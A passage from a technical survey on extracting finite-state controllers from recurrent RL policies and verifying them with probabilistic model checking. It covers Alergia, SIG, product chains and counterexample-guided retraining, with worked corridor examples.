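The parameter $\varepsilon$ bounds the probability of rejecting two nodes that really behave alike. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the test more lenient and the final machine smaller. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $G_0$ and $G_1$ differ by 0.009, below their limit of 0.199, so they pass. $G_0$ and $R_0$ differ by 0.94, above their limit of 0.121, so they fail.

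The algorithm also compares the two nodes' successors, then their successors, and so on down the tree. Merging $G_0$ with $G_1$ therefore requires that $G_1$ is compatible with $G_2$ and $G_2$ with $G_3$. All these pairs pass. Alergia then redirects the edge from $G_0$ to $G_1$ back to $G_0$, and adds the counts of $G_1$, $G_2$ and $G_3$ to those of $G_0$. The merged node has 595 left turns and 24 right turns, so the estimated probability of turning left is $595/619 \approx 0.961$. A slip now leaves the controller in the same node, as in the two-node controller written by hand.

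After the last merge, dividing the counts in the same way gives a joint distribution $\sigma(n', a \mid n, z)$ over the next node and the action. This is slightly more general than separate rules for action and memory, because the next node can depend on the action taken.

### Why the test matters

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution, so its bound is looser than necessary when a probability is close to 0 or 1. Suppose that after a slip the network turns left only 80 times out of 96 in $G_1$. Its error rate has risen from 4% to 17%, but the difference of 0.127 is still below the limit of 0.199, so the two nodes would merge.

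Hudák and colleagues instead use a chi-squared test of homogeneity, which compares the counts with those expected if both nodes shared a single distribution. For the erratic network, the statistic is 22.8, above the 3.84 threshold for rejection at the 5% level, so the nodes stay separate and the controller keeps track of the slip. Hudák and colleagues accept slightly larger controllers and longer verification times to distinguish nodes more sharply.

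No test is very informative with only a few visits. For $G_2$ and $G_3$, the Hoeffding limit is 0.99, so almost any behaviour would pass.

Missing data cause a different problem, which more runs would not fix. In Mao and colleagues' algorithm, two nodes automatically pass the test for any input that one of them never received. The robot sees only the lamp at the start and only the junction afterwards, so the root of the tree has no observation in common with $G_0$ or $R_0$. If the rule is applied literally to a tree with actions on its edges, both nodes are compatible with the root. The tests always use the counts in the original tree, so $R_0$ can still be merged into the root after $G_0$ has been. Merging both gives a one-node controller that turns left about half the time and reaches the dock with probability 0.42, compared with about 0.91 for the network.

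Mao and colleagues avoid such mergers by also trying unavailable inputs and recording the resulting error messages. A recording of a policy contains no such attempts, because the environment never shows the robot a junction at the start. Pooling the counts after each merge would solve the problem here, since the root would then have junction counts that conflict with those of $R_0$. Hudák and colleagues do not say how their version treats nodes without a common observation. Their controllers perform well, which suggests that mergers this damaging were uncommon in their benchmarks.

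### What the convergence result covers

According to Hudák and colleagues, if the network has an underlying controller, Alergia converges to it as the amount of data grows without limit, though the names of the nodes may differ. Mao and colleagues add that the probabilities of all linear temporal logic formulas then converge too. Their result assumes that the recording process keeps trying every input, which does not happen in the hall, and that the system is deterministic, meaning that the inputs and outputs so far determine its state.

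A recurrent policy meets the determinism condition because its memory update involves no chance. It is less clear that the policy has an underlying finite controller. Every network run in 32-bit arithmetic is technically a finite machine, but that machine may be far too large to recover from a million steps. The result is useful only if the network's hidden states fall into a modest number of groups whose members behave identically on every future sequence of observations.

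Mao and colleagues tested the algorithm, both when its conditions hold and when they do not, on a simulated slot machine whose player chooses which of three reels to spin next. The version with ten spins has 1,727 states. The algorithm built a tree with 482,943 nodes from a recording of two million symbols, then reduced it to exactly 1,727 states.

They then gave the middle reel two kinds of bar that looked identical but changed the odds on the other reels, so the same visible history could lead to different states. The learned models still approximated the overall chances of winning each prize well. But after bars on the first two reels, the true probability of getting a third bar on the next spin was at most 0.30, while the model for the ten-spin game gave 0.045. A controller that merges too many of a recurrent policy's hidden states could fail similarly, with good averages but large errors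 after particular histories, even though the policy has no hidden randomness of this kind.

### SIG: imitation with a fixed number of nodes

SIG, a self-interpretable Gumbel-softmax network, learns to imitate the original network using a fixed number of memory nodes. Hudák and colleagues also tried to train such a network directly by reinforcement learning, but the discrete memory hampered exploration and learning was much slower. Training an ordinary network first worked better, as it did for Koul and colleagues' Atari policies.

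SIG stores its memory in a vector $m_t$ with one entry per node. In the finished controller this vector is one-hot, with a 1 for the current node and 0 for all others. At each step, a gated recurrent unit combines $m_t$ with the observation $z_t$. One output layer then computes a distribution over actions, and another computes a score $p_i$ for each possible next node. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Only the memory vector passes to the next step.

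The controller draws its next node at random from these probabilities. To make this trainable, SIG adds an independent random number $g_i$ from the standard Gumbel distribution to each score. Picking the node with the largest $p_i + g_i$ reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly, but "pick the largest" has no useful gradient. SIG therefore uses a softened version during training, which *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) describes:

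$$y = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{p+g}{\tau}\right).$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close $y$ is to a one-hot vector. Suppose three nodes have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the random numbers are 0.1, 1.0 and −0.3. At $\tau = 1$ the memory vector is $(0.56, 0.39, 0.05)$, a blend of all three nodes. At $\tau = 0.1$ it is $(0.97, 0.03, 0.00)$. The temperature starts high and decreases along a cosine curve during training.

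The training goal is to predict the recorded actions. SIG minimizes the cross-entropy

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \alpha_\phi(a_t \mid m_t, z_t),$$

where $T$ is the number of recorded steps and $\alpha_\phi$ is SIG's action distribution. If the original policy turns left 96% of the time in some situation, this loss is lowest when SIG predicts left with probability 0.96, so it can learn a random policy from sampled actions alone. A black-box recording does not contain the full distributions that Koul and colleagues used for fine-tuning.

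To obtain the controller, Hudák and colleagues feed SIG every combination of a one-hot memory vector and an observation. For each pair they read off the action distribution and the distribution over next nodes, which become the entries $\alpha(a \mid n, z)$ and $\eta(n' \mid n, z)$. They then remove any nodes the controller can't reach from the start. A three-node controller requires about 474,000 queries in their benchmark with the most observations (about 158,000).

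### Do the criticisms of bottlenecks hold?

Hudák and colleagues designed SIG to correct three faults they find in quantized bottlenecks. Their experiments compare SIG with Alergia, not with a bottleneck, so readers have to judge the criticisms mainly by argument.

They object that the number of memory nodes grows exponentially with the number of bottleneck units. The number of possible codes does, but the number of nodes a policy actually uses does not, as Koul and colleagues' Pong machine showed. A designer could also limit the nodes by using very few units. Two units allow at most nine nodes, close to the limit of ten that was the largest Hudák and colleagues set for SIG. However, bottlenecks can only set limits that are powers of three, and wider ones set no useful limit.

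The lack of random memory updates does no harm to a faithful copy of the network, because the network's own updates are deterministic. Random updates help when the controller has few nodes. For example, if a policy waits ten steps before it acts, a deterministic controller that receives the same observation throughout needs about ten nodes to count them. A controller with two nodes could switch from "wait" to "act" with probability 0.1 at each step, which gives the right average delay. But it would act on exactly the tenth step in only about 4% of runs, so it would be a poor substitute if the timing mattered for safety.

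The complaint about biased gradients also applies to SIG. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) explains that the Gumbel-softmax gradient is unbiased for the softened objective but biased for the original, discrete one. Lower temperatures tend to reduce the bias but increase the variance. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a variant that uses one-hot samples in the network and the softened version only for the gradient. An advantage of the straight-through approach is that its estimates tend to have low variance, according to *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020).

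SIG never rounds its memory during training, so the mismatch appears only at extraction, when one-hot vectors replace the blends on which the network learned. The designer can reduce this mismatch by lowering the temperature, which is better than having a fixed bias, though some bias remains.

### Size and guarantees

The designer sets an upper limit on the number of nodes in a SIG controller before training. Hudák and colleagues set it to three in their single-environment experiments. On the same benchmarks, Alergia, with no tuning, produced controllers with an average of 4 to 20 nodes, which took up to six times as long to check as SIG's. The smaller SIG controllers performed about as well as Alergia's, and sometimes better. But the designer doesn't know the right number of nodes beforehand, and a limit that is too low forces SIG to use the same memory node for different situations.

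The size of an Alergia controller depends mainly on the data, though $\varepsilon$ gives some indirect control. Mao and colleagues choose it automatically by maximizing the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\log P_A(S) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,|A|\log N,$$

where $P_A(S)$ is the probability that the model $A$ assigns to the recording $S$, $|A|$ is the model's number of parameters, and $N$ is the number of recorded symbols. This penalizes nodes that barely improve the fit, but it does not let a designer ask for, say, five.

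Hudák and colleagues note that automata learning typically struggles with large sets of observations and actions. When there are thousands of possible observations, few runs follow the same path through the prefix tree for long, so most nodes have too few visits for a meaningful test. SIG can generalize from similar observations, and it fills in every entry of the controller, including node-observation pairs that never occurred in the recording, for which Alergia has no counts. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) addresses the same difficulty for networks that classify strings. Its method combines state merging with abstract interpretation, a technique that replaces exact values with larger, simpler sets. The method can handle even infinite sets of inputs.

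Alergia has a convergence result for unlimited data, but SIG has none, and its training can end in a poor solution however much data it receives. This advantage may be small in practice, because neither method bounds the difference between the network and a controller extracted from a million steps.

### Asking the network questions

Alergia and SIG learn only from recorded data, while query-based methods choose which inputs to run. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applies Angluin's L\* algorithm to networks that accept or reject strings. L\* queries whether the network accepts particular strings, which can be answered by running the network on them. Once the answers are consistent enough to define an automaton, L\* builds one and queries whether it is correct. If it is not, L\* needs a counterexample,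 a string on which the automaton and the network disagree.

Testing every string is impossible, so Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed automaton with a coarse grouping of the network's hidden states. They refine the grouping only as far as the comparison requires, which avoids an explosion in the number of states. *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the network as a black box and searches for counterexamples with systematic tests. Neither method was designed for policies that choose actions at random, but *Learning deterministic weighted automata with queries and counterexamples* (2019) adapts L\* to networks that output probabilities, allowing for small differences between those probabilities.

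Queries would solve the problem with the root of the tree in the hall, because one could show the network a junction at the start and observe its response. They could also make the controller larger than necessary. The environment never produces a junction at the start, so training did not shape the network's response to one, but an exact copy would still have to reproduce that response.

In *Learning minimal automata with recurrent neural networks*, Aichernig, König and colleagues (2024) train a network on recorded behaviour to have the structure of an automaton. An extra term in the training loss constrains the network's memory. When the number of states is unknown, they repeatedly adjust the architecture to find the smallest automaton. They recovered the correct minimal automaton in every case they considered. SIG follows a similar principle, and Hudák and colleagues say that it adds random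 actions and memory updates and converges faster.

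## Combining the controller with the environment and checking the result

The probability of a crash depends on both the extracted controller and how the environment reacts to its actions. As with the robot in the hall, the model checker therefore needs the pairs of environment state and memory node, and the probability of moving from each pair to every other.

### The product chain

These pairs and their transition probabilities form the product chain. It starts in $\langle s_0, n_0\rangle$, the initial state paired with the initial node. Hudák and colleagues define its transitions as

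$$P(\langle s',n'\rangle \mid \langle s,n\rangle) = \Big(\sum_{a}\alpha(a\mid n,z)\,T(s'\mid s,a)\Big)\,\eta(n'\mid n,z), \qquad z=O(s).$$

The sum is the probability that the environment moves to $s'$, averaged over the controller's actions. The factor after it is the probability that the memory moves to $n'$. The reward of a pair is also an average over actions, $\sum_a \alpha(a\mid n,z)\,R(s,a)$.

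The result is a Markov chain because the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current pair. The state determines the observation, and the observation and node together determine the probabilities of each action and each next node. The model checker works with the true state $s$, although the controller's behaviour depends on $s$ only through the observation $z$.

If the memory update also depends on the action, the factor $\eta$ moves inside the sum. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, give an example in which the controller picks an action with probability 0.5, the environment moves to a certain state with probability 0.6, and the memory stays in its node with probability 0.5, so the transition has probability $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.15$. For an Alergia controller, the joint distribution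 $\sigma(n',a\mid n,z)$ replaces both $\alpha$ and $\eta$.

The formula must also follow the controller's convention for when memory is updated. The update in the formula above uses the observation before the action, while Carr and colleagues build their memory table from the observation after it. Suppose the two-node controller from the hall example, which has to read the lamp at the entrance, were given the later observation. Its first update would use "junction" instead, so the controller would never leave node 1, and the computed probability of docking would be 0.475 instead of the correct 0.95.

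Simulating the controller in the environment can catch such mistakes with little computation. Hudák and colleagues did this and found that the simulated values were close to the verified ones.

### Three controllers in a corridor

An agent sees a cue, left or right with probability 1/2 each, and enters a corridor. After each step the corridor ends with probability 0.1, so it lasts ten steps on average. At the junction the agent must turn to the cued side, and it crashes if it turns the other way. The model has eight states. Six are the left and right versions of the cue, the corridor and the junction, and the other two are "goal" and "crash". The agent cannot distinguish the two versions of the corridor or of the junction. The requirement is that the agent eventually crashes with probability at most 0.05, written $P_{\le 0.05}(\lozenge\,\mathit{crash})$.

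The first controller has two nodes, "left" and "right". The cue sets the node, the node stays the same in the corridor, and the agent turns to the side the node indicates. Only 8 of the 16 possible pairs of node and environment state are reachable, and none of them contains the crash state, so the crash probability is 0.

The second controller has a single node and always turns left. It crashes after every right cue, so its crash probability is 0.5, ten times the limit.

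The third controller is a forgetful version of the first. At each corridor step, its "right" node switches to "left" with probability 0.02. Let $x$ be the crash probability from the right-cued corridor with the node still at "right". The formula gives four possible next pairs:

| Next environment state | Next node | Probability | Crash probability from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | right | $0.9 \times 0.98 = 0.882$ | $x$ |
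| Corridor | left | $0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.018$ | 1 |
| Junction | right | $0.1 \times 0.98 = 0.098$ | 0 |
| Junction | left | $0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.002$ | 1 |

Adding up the last two columns gives

$$x = 0.02 + 0.882\,x, \qquad x = \frac{0.02}{0.118} \approx 0.1695.$$

The "left" node never switches, so runs with a left cue never crash. The overall crash probability is therefore $0.5 \times 0.1695 \approx 0.085$, which violates the 5% limit. The error rate is only 2% per step, but the controller has to retain the cue for ten steps on average, so the risk accumulates.

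The same equation shows how reliable the memory would have to be. With a switching probability of $\varepsilon$, the crash probability after a right cue is $x = \varepsilon/(0.1+0.9\,\varepsilon)$. This must be at most 0.1, so $\varepsilon$ must be at most about 0.011.

Junges and colleagues generalize this idea by leaving all the controller's probabilities as unknown parameters, which turns the product into a parametric Markov chain. Every valid choice of parameters corresponds to one controller with the given number of nodes, so finding a good controller means searching for good parameter values. One parameter is easy to handle, but the number of parameters grows with the number of observations, the number of actions and the square of the number of nodes. The search is NP-hard even for controllers without memory.

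### How the model checker gets its numbers

According to *A storm is Coming* (2017), most of Storm's engines first build the whole model in memory. For a product chain, they start from the initial pair and follow every transition with positive probability until they find no new pairs.

The checker then has to find the pairs from which the target is unreachable and set their values to 0. Without this step, the equations can have more than one solution. In the corridor, the agent never leaves the goal, so the equation for the goal is $x = x$, which is true for any number. Once these values are fixed, the remaining linear equations have a unique solution, and *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) lists several interchangeable solvers for them.

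Expected rewards come from a similar system. The value of a pair is its own reward plus the average value of its successors:

$$V(\langle s,n\rangle) = R(\langle s,n\rangle) + \sum_{\langle s',n'\rangle} P(\langle s',n'\rangle \mid \langle s,n\rangle)\,V(\langle s',n'\rangle).$$

The expected number of steps in the corridor, $y$, satisfies $y = 1 + 0.9\,y$, so $y = 10$. The cue and the turn bring the total to 12. The total is the same for all three controllers, because a wrong turn takes as many steps as a correct one. A limit on the expected number of steps would therefore not distinguish the safe controller from the one that crashes half the time.

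The equation has an exact solution, but a computer may only approximate it. A common method starts with $x = 0$ and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation, which gives 0.02, then 0.0376, then 0.0532, and so on. If the solver stops as soon as a step changes the value by less than 0.001, it returns 0.162, which is more than 0.007 too low. The error is larger in chains with loops that rarely end, because each step then changes the value very little. The error matters when the result is close to the limit. Solving the equations directly or computing bounds from both sides avoids the problem.

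The solution contains a value for every pair, not only the initial one. In the forgetful controller's chain, the crash probability in the right-cued corridor is 0.17 when the node is "right" and 1 when it is "left", which shows that the fault is in the memory. These values are also the starting point for generating counterexamples, which guide repairs.

### Tasks that never finish

Reachability, safety and "avoid X until a" properties need only the product chain. For "avoid X until a", the checker sets the value of forbidden pairs to 0 and of goal pairs to 1. A patrol property needs more than the product chain because it is not completed at any single moment.

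Suppose that the agent receives a new cue after every successful turn. It has to visit the left goal and the right goal infinitely often and never crash:

$$\square\lozenge\,\mathit{goal}_L \;\wedge\; \square\lozenge\,\mathit{goal}_R \;\wedge\; \square\,\neg\mathit{crash}.$$

Carr and colleagues check a property of the same form for a robot that moves back and forth between two locations on a slippery grid. They translate the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels of the states a run visits. The automaton has one or more pairs $(L_i, K_i)$ of sets of its own states. It accepts a run if, for some $i$, the run visits $L_i$ infinitely often and $K_i$ only finitely often.

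Four states are enough for the patrol: "needs left", "needs right", "round complete" and "failed". Reaching the left goal moves the automaton from "needs left" to "needs right", and reaching the right goal then moves it to "round complete". From there it starts a new round. A crash moves it to "failed", where it stays. $L_1$ contains only "round complete", and $K_1$ contains only "failed".

The full product consists of triples $\langle s,n,q\rangle$ of environment state, memory node and automaton state. When the environment moves to $s'$, the labels of $s'$ determine the automaton's next state, so adding the automaton does not change the transition probabilities. The automaton has to be deterministic because several possible next states would introduce a choice, and the product would no longer be a Markov chain. The automaton only tracks progress and does not affect the controller's actions.

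A finite Markov chain eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and then visits every state in the group infinitely often. Such a group is called a bottom strongly connected component. The component satisfies the formula if, for some $i$, it contains a state from $L_i$ and none from $K_i$. The probability that the chain satisfies the formula is therefore the probability that it reaches a satisfying component, which the checker finds by solving linear equations as before.

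The first controller satisfies the patrol formula with probability 1, and the forgetful controller satisfies it with probability 0. The forgetful controller crashes in 8.5% of rounds, so it has a 41% chance of completing ten rounds without crashing and is certain to crash eventually.

A very small error has the same effect. SIG computes its memory updates with a softmax, which gives every node a positive probability. If a controller switched from "right" to "left" with a probability of one in a million per step, it would crash only about once in 200,000 rounds, but the probability of satisfying the patrol formula would still be 0. A designer can round such values down to 0 and check the rounded controller, or compute the probability of surviving a fixed number of rounds.

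The automaton can be very large in the worst case, but Carr and colleagues note that good translation tools keep it small in practice. They estimate that using it in both training and checking added about 150% to the computation time. In their published results for the delivery and slippery-grid tasks, the increase ranges from 11% to 132%.

### When the environment has choices of its own

The controller determines the agent's choices, but the environment may still leave other choices open, for example because it contains another agent whose behaviour we don't want to make assumptions about. The product is then a Markov decision process, and its crash probability is a range between the lowest and highest values that the remaining choices can produce.

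Suppose an opponent decides when the corridor ends and can see the controller's memory node. The opponent chooses "end" or "continue" at each step but has to end the corridor eventually. In the worst case, the forgetful controller's crash probability after a right cue is

$$u = \max\{\,0.02,\;\; 0.02 + 0.98\,u\,\}.$$

The first term covers ending the corridor now, in which case the node switches on the last step with probability 0.02, and the second covers continuing. The solution is $u = 1$, because the opponent can continue the corridor until the node has switched. For the best case, "min" replaces "max" and the solution is 0.02, which results from ending the corridor after one step. Since only half the cues are on the right, the overall crash probability lies between 0.01 and 0.5.

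| Controller | Nodes | Reachable pairs | Crash probability, random corridor | At most 0.05? | Range with an opponent | At most 0.05 for every opponent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers the cue | 2 | 8 | 0 | yes | 0 | yes |
| Always turns left | 1 | 8 | 0.5 | no | 0.5 | no |
| Forgetful | 2 | 11 | 0.085 | no | 0.01 to 0.5 | no |

An upper limit on the crash probability has to hold for the highest value in the range. The lowest value depends on the condition that the corridor must end. An opponent who could extend the corridor forever would reduce the crash probability to 0, but the agent would never reach the goal. A designer who lets the environment choose should therefore check both that the agent avoids crashes and that it reaches the goal.

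Equations with a maximum or minimum are called Bellman equations, and *A storm is Coming* lists separate solvers for them. The opponent in these equations can base its choices on the full state and the controller's node. Few real environments respond to that much information, so the worst-case result can be too pessimistic. This makes little difference in the corridor, because an opponent who couldn't see the node could still push the crash probability arbitrarily close to 0.5 by waiting long enough.

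### Missing entries in the controller's table

The product formula requires values of $\alpha$ and $\eta$ for every pair of node and observation that can occur, but a recording contains only the pairs visited during simulation. The model checker follows every transition with positive probability, however small, so it can reach pairs that are missing from the recording.

Carr and colleagues find the controller's action probabilities by querying the network for every node and observation, but take its memory updates from simulated runs. In their obstacle-avoidance task, with 256 observations, 4 actions and 8 nodes, the table of memory updates has 8,192 cells. They do not specify what happens in cells that the runs never filled.

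SIG has no such blanks because Hudák and colleagues query it for every pair of memory node and observation. Many of these queries are unnecessary, since the environment can never produce some of the pairs. One could instead query the network while building the product, whenever a new pair appears. This would fill exactly the cells the checker needs. It requires a network that can start from a given memory node, so it would not work for an Alergia controller built from recorded behaviour alone.

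If queries are impossible, the designer has to complete the table in some other way. Suppose fog hides the corridor at each step with probability 0.001, and the agent then observes "fog". The controller that remembers the cue was extracted from 100 recorded runs, which contain about 500 corridor steps with the node at "right". There is a 61% chance that none of these steps had fog, in which case the table has no update for "right" and "fog". About 1% of runs with a right cue reach this blank cell, or 0.5% of all runs.

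The simplest way to complete the controller is to add a default entry. If the default is to stay in the current node, the crash probability is 0. If the default is to return to the initial node, "left", the agent crashes in every run that reaches the cell, so the crash probability is 0.005. Both results are correct for the completed controller. Any default is legitimate if the designer intends to use that controller, because the check includes it. But if the network itself will act, the default is a guess about the network's behaviour.

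An unsafe sink is more cautious. It is a special state that counts as a crash, and every run that reaches a blank cell moves to it. The resulting crash probability, 0.005, is an upper bound for any way of filling the cell. This is well below the limit of 0.05, so the blank doesn't matter here. If the limit were 0.001, the designer would need more data. Sinks do not work well for expected costs, because a run that ends in the sink never reaches the goal and its cost may be infinite.

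A nondeterministic completion allows every possible next node and computes the range of results, as for an environment with choices. In the example, the range is 0 to 0.005. This is often more informative than a sink, since a wrong memory node does not always lead to a crash. However, the checker can use a different next node each time a run reaches the cell, while a real table has one fixed entry, so the computed range is safe but may be wider than necessary. The parametric chains of Junges and colleagues avoid this by using one parameter for each pair of node and observation, but they bring back the harder search problem.

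### Matching the model's observations to the controller's inputs

The environment model must produce exactly the symbols that the controller reads. Hudák and colleagues ensure this by using the same model file for training and checking. Storm reads the file and converts it into arrays of transition probabilities, and their simulator runs on these arrays. Hudák and colleagues add reward bonuses and discount later rewards during training to help the network learn, but the checker uses the original, undiscounted objective.

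Junges and colleagues also require that states with the same observation allow the same actions. Otherwise the observation would not determine whether an action is legal, and the product formula would contain transitions that the model doesn't define.

In the obstacle-avoidance task, observations are easy to model because the positions of the agent and the obstacles determine them. An observation shows which of eight positions around the agent contain obstacles, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible observations.

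Image observations are much harder to handle. The controllers that Koul and colleagues extracted for Atari games read codes that a feature extractor and an autoencoder compute from the screen. Combining such a controller with a model requires knowing which code each environment state produces. If a simulator can draw the screen for every state, one can run each image through the same two components and store the code, but this is only practical if the number of states is manageable. If the extraction merged some of the symbols, the model has to apply the same merging.

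With a real camera, the same state can produce many different images and so different codes. The model then needs a probability for each code in each state, estimated from labelled images. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 test images produce the code for the wrong cue. The controller that remembers the cue would then have an estimated crash probability of 0.03, all of it caused by perception errors, with a standard error of about 0.005. The model checker's result is no more certain than the estimated error rate, however precisely it solves the equations.

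Errors in successive images can also be correlated. Suppose the agent sees the cue in three images and follows the majority. If each image has an independent 3% chance of error, the agent decides wrongly in only 0.26% of runs. If the errors come from glare that spoils all three images together, it decides wrongly in 3% of runs. A model that draws a new error for every image would then underestimate the rate of wrong decisions by more than a factor of ten. Including the glare in the environment state corrects this but makes the model larger.

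### How large the product gets

The product has at most $|S| \times |N|$ pairs, so its size grows in proportion to the number of nodes. Adding an automaton multiplies the size again by the automaton's number of states. Carr and colleagues report the following figures for the obstacle-avoidance task, using controllers whose memory structure they designed by hand. The times cover the whole procedure, including training.

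| Grid | States with 2 nodes | States with 8 nodes | Time with 2 nodes | Time with 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 13,373 | 53,477 | 47 s | 85 s |
| 5 × 5 | 33,357 | 133,413 | 160 s | 253 s |
| 10 × 10 | 475,053 | 1,900,197 | 1,185 s | 1,489 s |

Quadrupling the number of nodes quadrupled the number of states but increased the total time by only 26% to 80%. In a run with an automatically extracted controller on the 5 × 5 grid, model checking took 2.2 of the 312 seconds. Training took 206 seconds, and extracting the controller and building the product took 80 seconds.

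Larger models change this balance. On a 40 × 40 grid, the procedure exceeded its time limit of 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours). Carr and colleagues attribute this mainly to creating and then checking the product chain.

The number of transitions can grow faster than the number of pairs. If memory updates are deterministic, each environment transition appears at most once per node. With SIG's softmax, the controller can move from any node to any node, so each environment transition can appear $|N|^2$ times. That is 9 times instead of 3 with three nodes, and 400 instead of 20 with twenty nodes.

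Storm can store a model as a sparse matrix, which lists only the non-zero probabilities, or as a decision diagram, which saves space by sharing repeated structure. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm (Extended Abstract)* (2016) recommends matrices for small and medium-sized models and describes diagrams as able to represent gigantic ones. Diagrams probably help less with an extracted controller, because a softmax produces a slightly different probability in almost every entry, so few values repeat.

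## Using a failed check to improve the controller or the network

A failed check rules out one controller, but the model checker also returns a success probability for every pair of environment state and memory node, which shows where the controller goes wrong. Between 2019 and 2021, Carr and colleagues developed a loop that uses these probabilities. It extracts a controller from a network and checks it. If the check fails, it either retrains the network or allows the next controller more memory, and then starts again.

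The networks in this loop learn by imitating a teacher that can see the full state of the environment, rather than by reinforcement learning. Several of the loop's weaknesses follow from this choice.

### Three versions of the loop

In *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), Carr, Jansen and colleagues designed the controller's memory updates by hand. One of their rules moves the controller to the next memory node whenever an observation repeats. They add the memory node to the environment model, so the network only has to learn which action to take for each combination of observation and node. This makes the controller easy to extract, because one can query the network for every combination. But the designer has to know in advance what is worth remembering.

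In 2020, Carr and colleagues replaced the handcrafted memory with a quantized bottleneck, so that the memory structure came from the network. They also introduced a test for deciding whether to retrain or add memory. In 2021, they kept the bottleneck and the test, and added a new source of training data: a product of the environment and an automaton for the task.

### A teacher that sees everything

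To produce training data, Carr and colleagues first ignore partial observability and use Storm to compute a policy that satisfies the requirement when the state is fully observable. This computation is feasible for models with millions of states. They run the policy and record the observations and actions but not the states. They then train an LSTM to predict the policy's next action from the history.

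The training sets for Navigation, the obstacle-avoidance task from the previous section, ranged from about 1,500 samples for a 4 × 4 grid to a million for the largest grids. For grids of 20 × 20 and above, the samples came from a 10 × 10 grid, which works because the observations describe only the agent's immediate surroundings. The networks' accuracy on the training data was between 84% and 90%. Some mismatch is unavoidable because the teacher uses information the network does not have.

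In the hall with the charging dock, such a teacher always turns towards the dock. The recordings contain the lamp's colour followed by the correct turn, so a network can learn the connection. But this only works because the robot passes the lamp anyway. If the lamp were in a side room, the teacher would never go there, because it already has the dock's location, and the recordings would contain no examples of looking at the lamp.

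RockSample, a standard planning benchmark, has this problem. A rover earns rewards for drilling good rocks, and a "check" action gives a noisy reading of whether a rock is good. The teacher knows which rocks are good, so it never checks. Carr and colleagues therefore made the agent check the closest rock from time to time, a fix they call far from optimal. On the three versions of the benchmark, the extracted controllers earned 16.11, 15.00 and 19.53, while a conventional planner earned 18.04, 19.23 and at least 21.46. Controllers with handcrafted memory also did better than the extracted ones on all three.

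### Finding the critical pairs

After a failed check, the loop searches for critical pairs, from which the probability of violating the requirement exceeds a threshold. The set of these pairs is the counterexample. Carr and colleagues allow the threshold to vary from state to state.

In the corridor example from the previous section, the one-node controller always turns left. With the threshold at 0.05, the same as the limit on crashes, the critical pairs are the right-hand versions of the cue, the corridor and the junction, each combined with the only memory node. The left-hand versions are not critical because the controller never crashes from them. The crash state also exceeds the threshold, but the agent has no meaningful choice there.

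A controller can pass the check and still have critical pairs. The requirement limits only the crash probability from the start, so a pair that the controller rarely reaches may be very dangerous without causing a violation.

### Retraining or more memory

The loop now has to decide what to change. For each critical pair, it takes the controller's distribution $\mu$ over the action set $A$ and computes the entropy

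$$\mathcal{H}(\mu) = -\sum_{a \in A} \mu(a)\,\log_{|A|}\mu(a).$$

The entropy is 0 if the controller always takes the same action and 1 if all actions are equally likely. The loop averages the entropy over all critical pairs. If the average is above a threshold $\eta$ (0.5 in the worked example), the loop generates new data and retrains the network. Otherwise it adds a unit to the bottleneck, which triples the number of possible memory codes, and extracts a new controller.

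A nearly uniform choice among actions in a critical situation suggests that the network has not learned what to do there. If the controller instead clearly prefers a wrong action, the network itself may still choose correctly, and the controller may have merged situations that the network distinguishes.

The 2020 paper is inconsistent about when to add memory and when to retrain. In its outline, the loop adds memory when the entropy is high and retrains when it is low. In its later section on improving the policy, the loop retrains when the entropy is high, as it does in the 2021 article. This second rule also fits the reasoning and the worked example, where the one-node controller always goes up in the five-state environment. The entropy at that controller's two critical pairs is 0, so the loop adds memory and obtains the two-node controller.

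### Generating better training data

If the loop retrains, it first changes the teacher. The original teacher can choose different actions in two states that look the same to the network. The loop therefore looks for a single action distribution $\pi(a \mid z)$ for all states with the observation $z$, and makes the worst of these states as good as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{s:\,O(s)=z}\;\sum_a \pi(a\mid z)\sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,p^*(s').$$

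Here $p^*(s')$ is the probability of success from the next state $s'$. The loop takes this probability from the last check. The objective is the minimum of several linear functions, so a linear program can solve the problem.

Suppose two cells of a grid look alike. Going up succeeds with probability 0.9 from the first cell and 0.2 from the second, while going right succeeds with probability 0.7 from either. The original teacher goes up in the first cell and right in the second. A network that cannot distinguish the cells cannot copy that policy. The linear program chooses "right" in both, which guarantees a success probability of 0.7 and is easy to imitate.

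The method is less suitable when the agent could tell the states apart by using memory. At the junction in the corridor, the linear program does not use the cue and gives each turn a probability of 0.5. Recordings of this teacher would contain as many wrong turns as correct ones, although the original recordings showed the network how to use the cue. The 2019 version can avoid this because it treats the memory node as part of the observation. If the nodes store the cue, the linear program can choose a different turn for each node. Carr and colleagues acknowledge that the local change does not solve the whole problem, but expect it to improve the data.

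The loop then runs the new teacher from the critical states to give the network more practice in the situations where the controller failed. The preprint of the 2020 paper describes a simpler variant that instead runs a policy for the fully observable environment from those states. These runs still include the correct turns in the corridor, but a run that starts at the junction does not include the cue, so the network can learn to turn right when there was no cue, which is not what it needs.

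Carr and colleagues suggest that the same idea could help in reinforcement learning, where training episodes could start from randomly chosen critical states, but they did not test this.

### Does the entropy test choose correctly?

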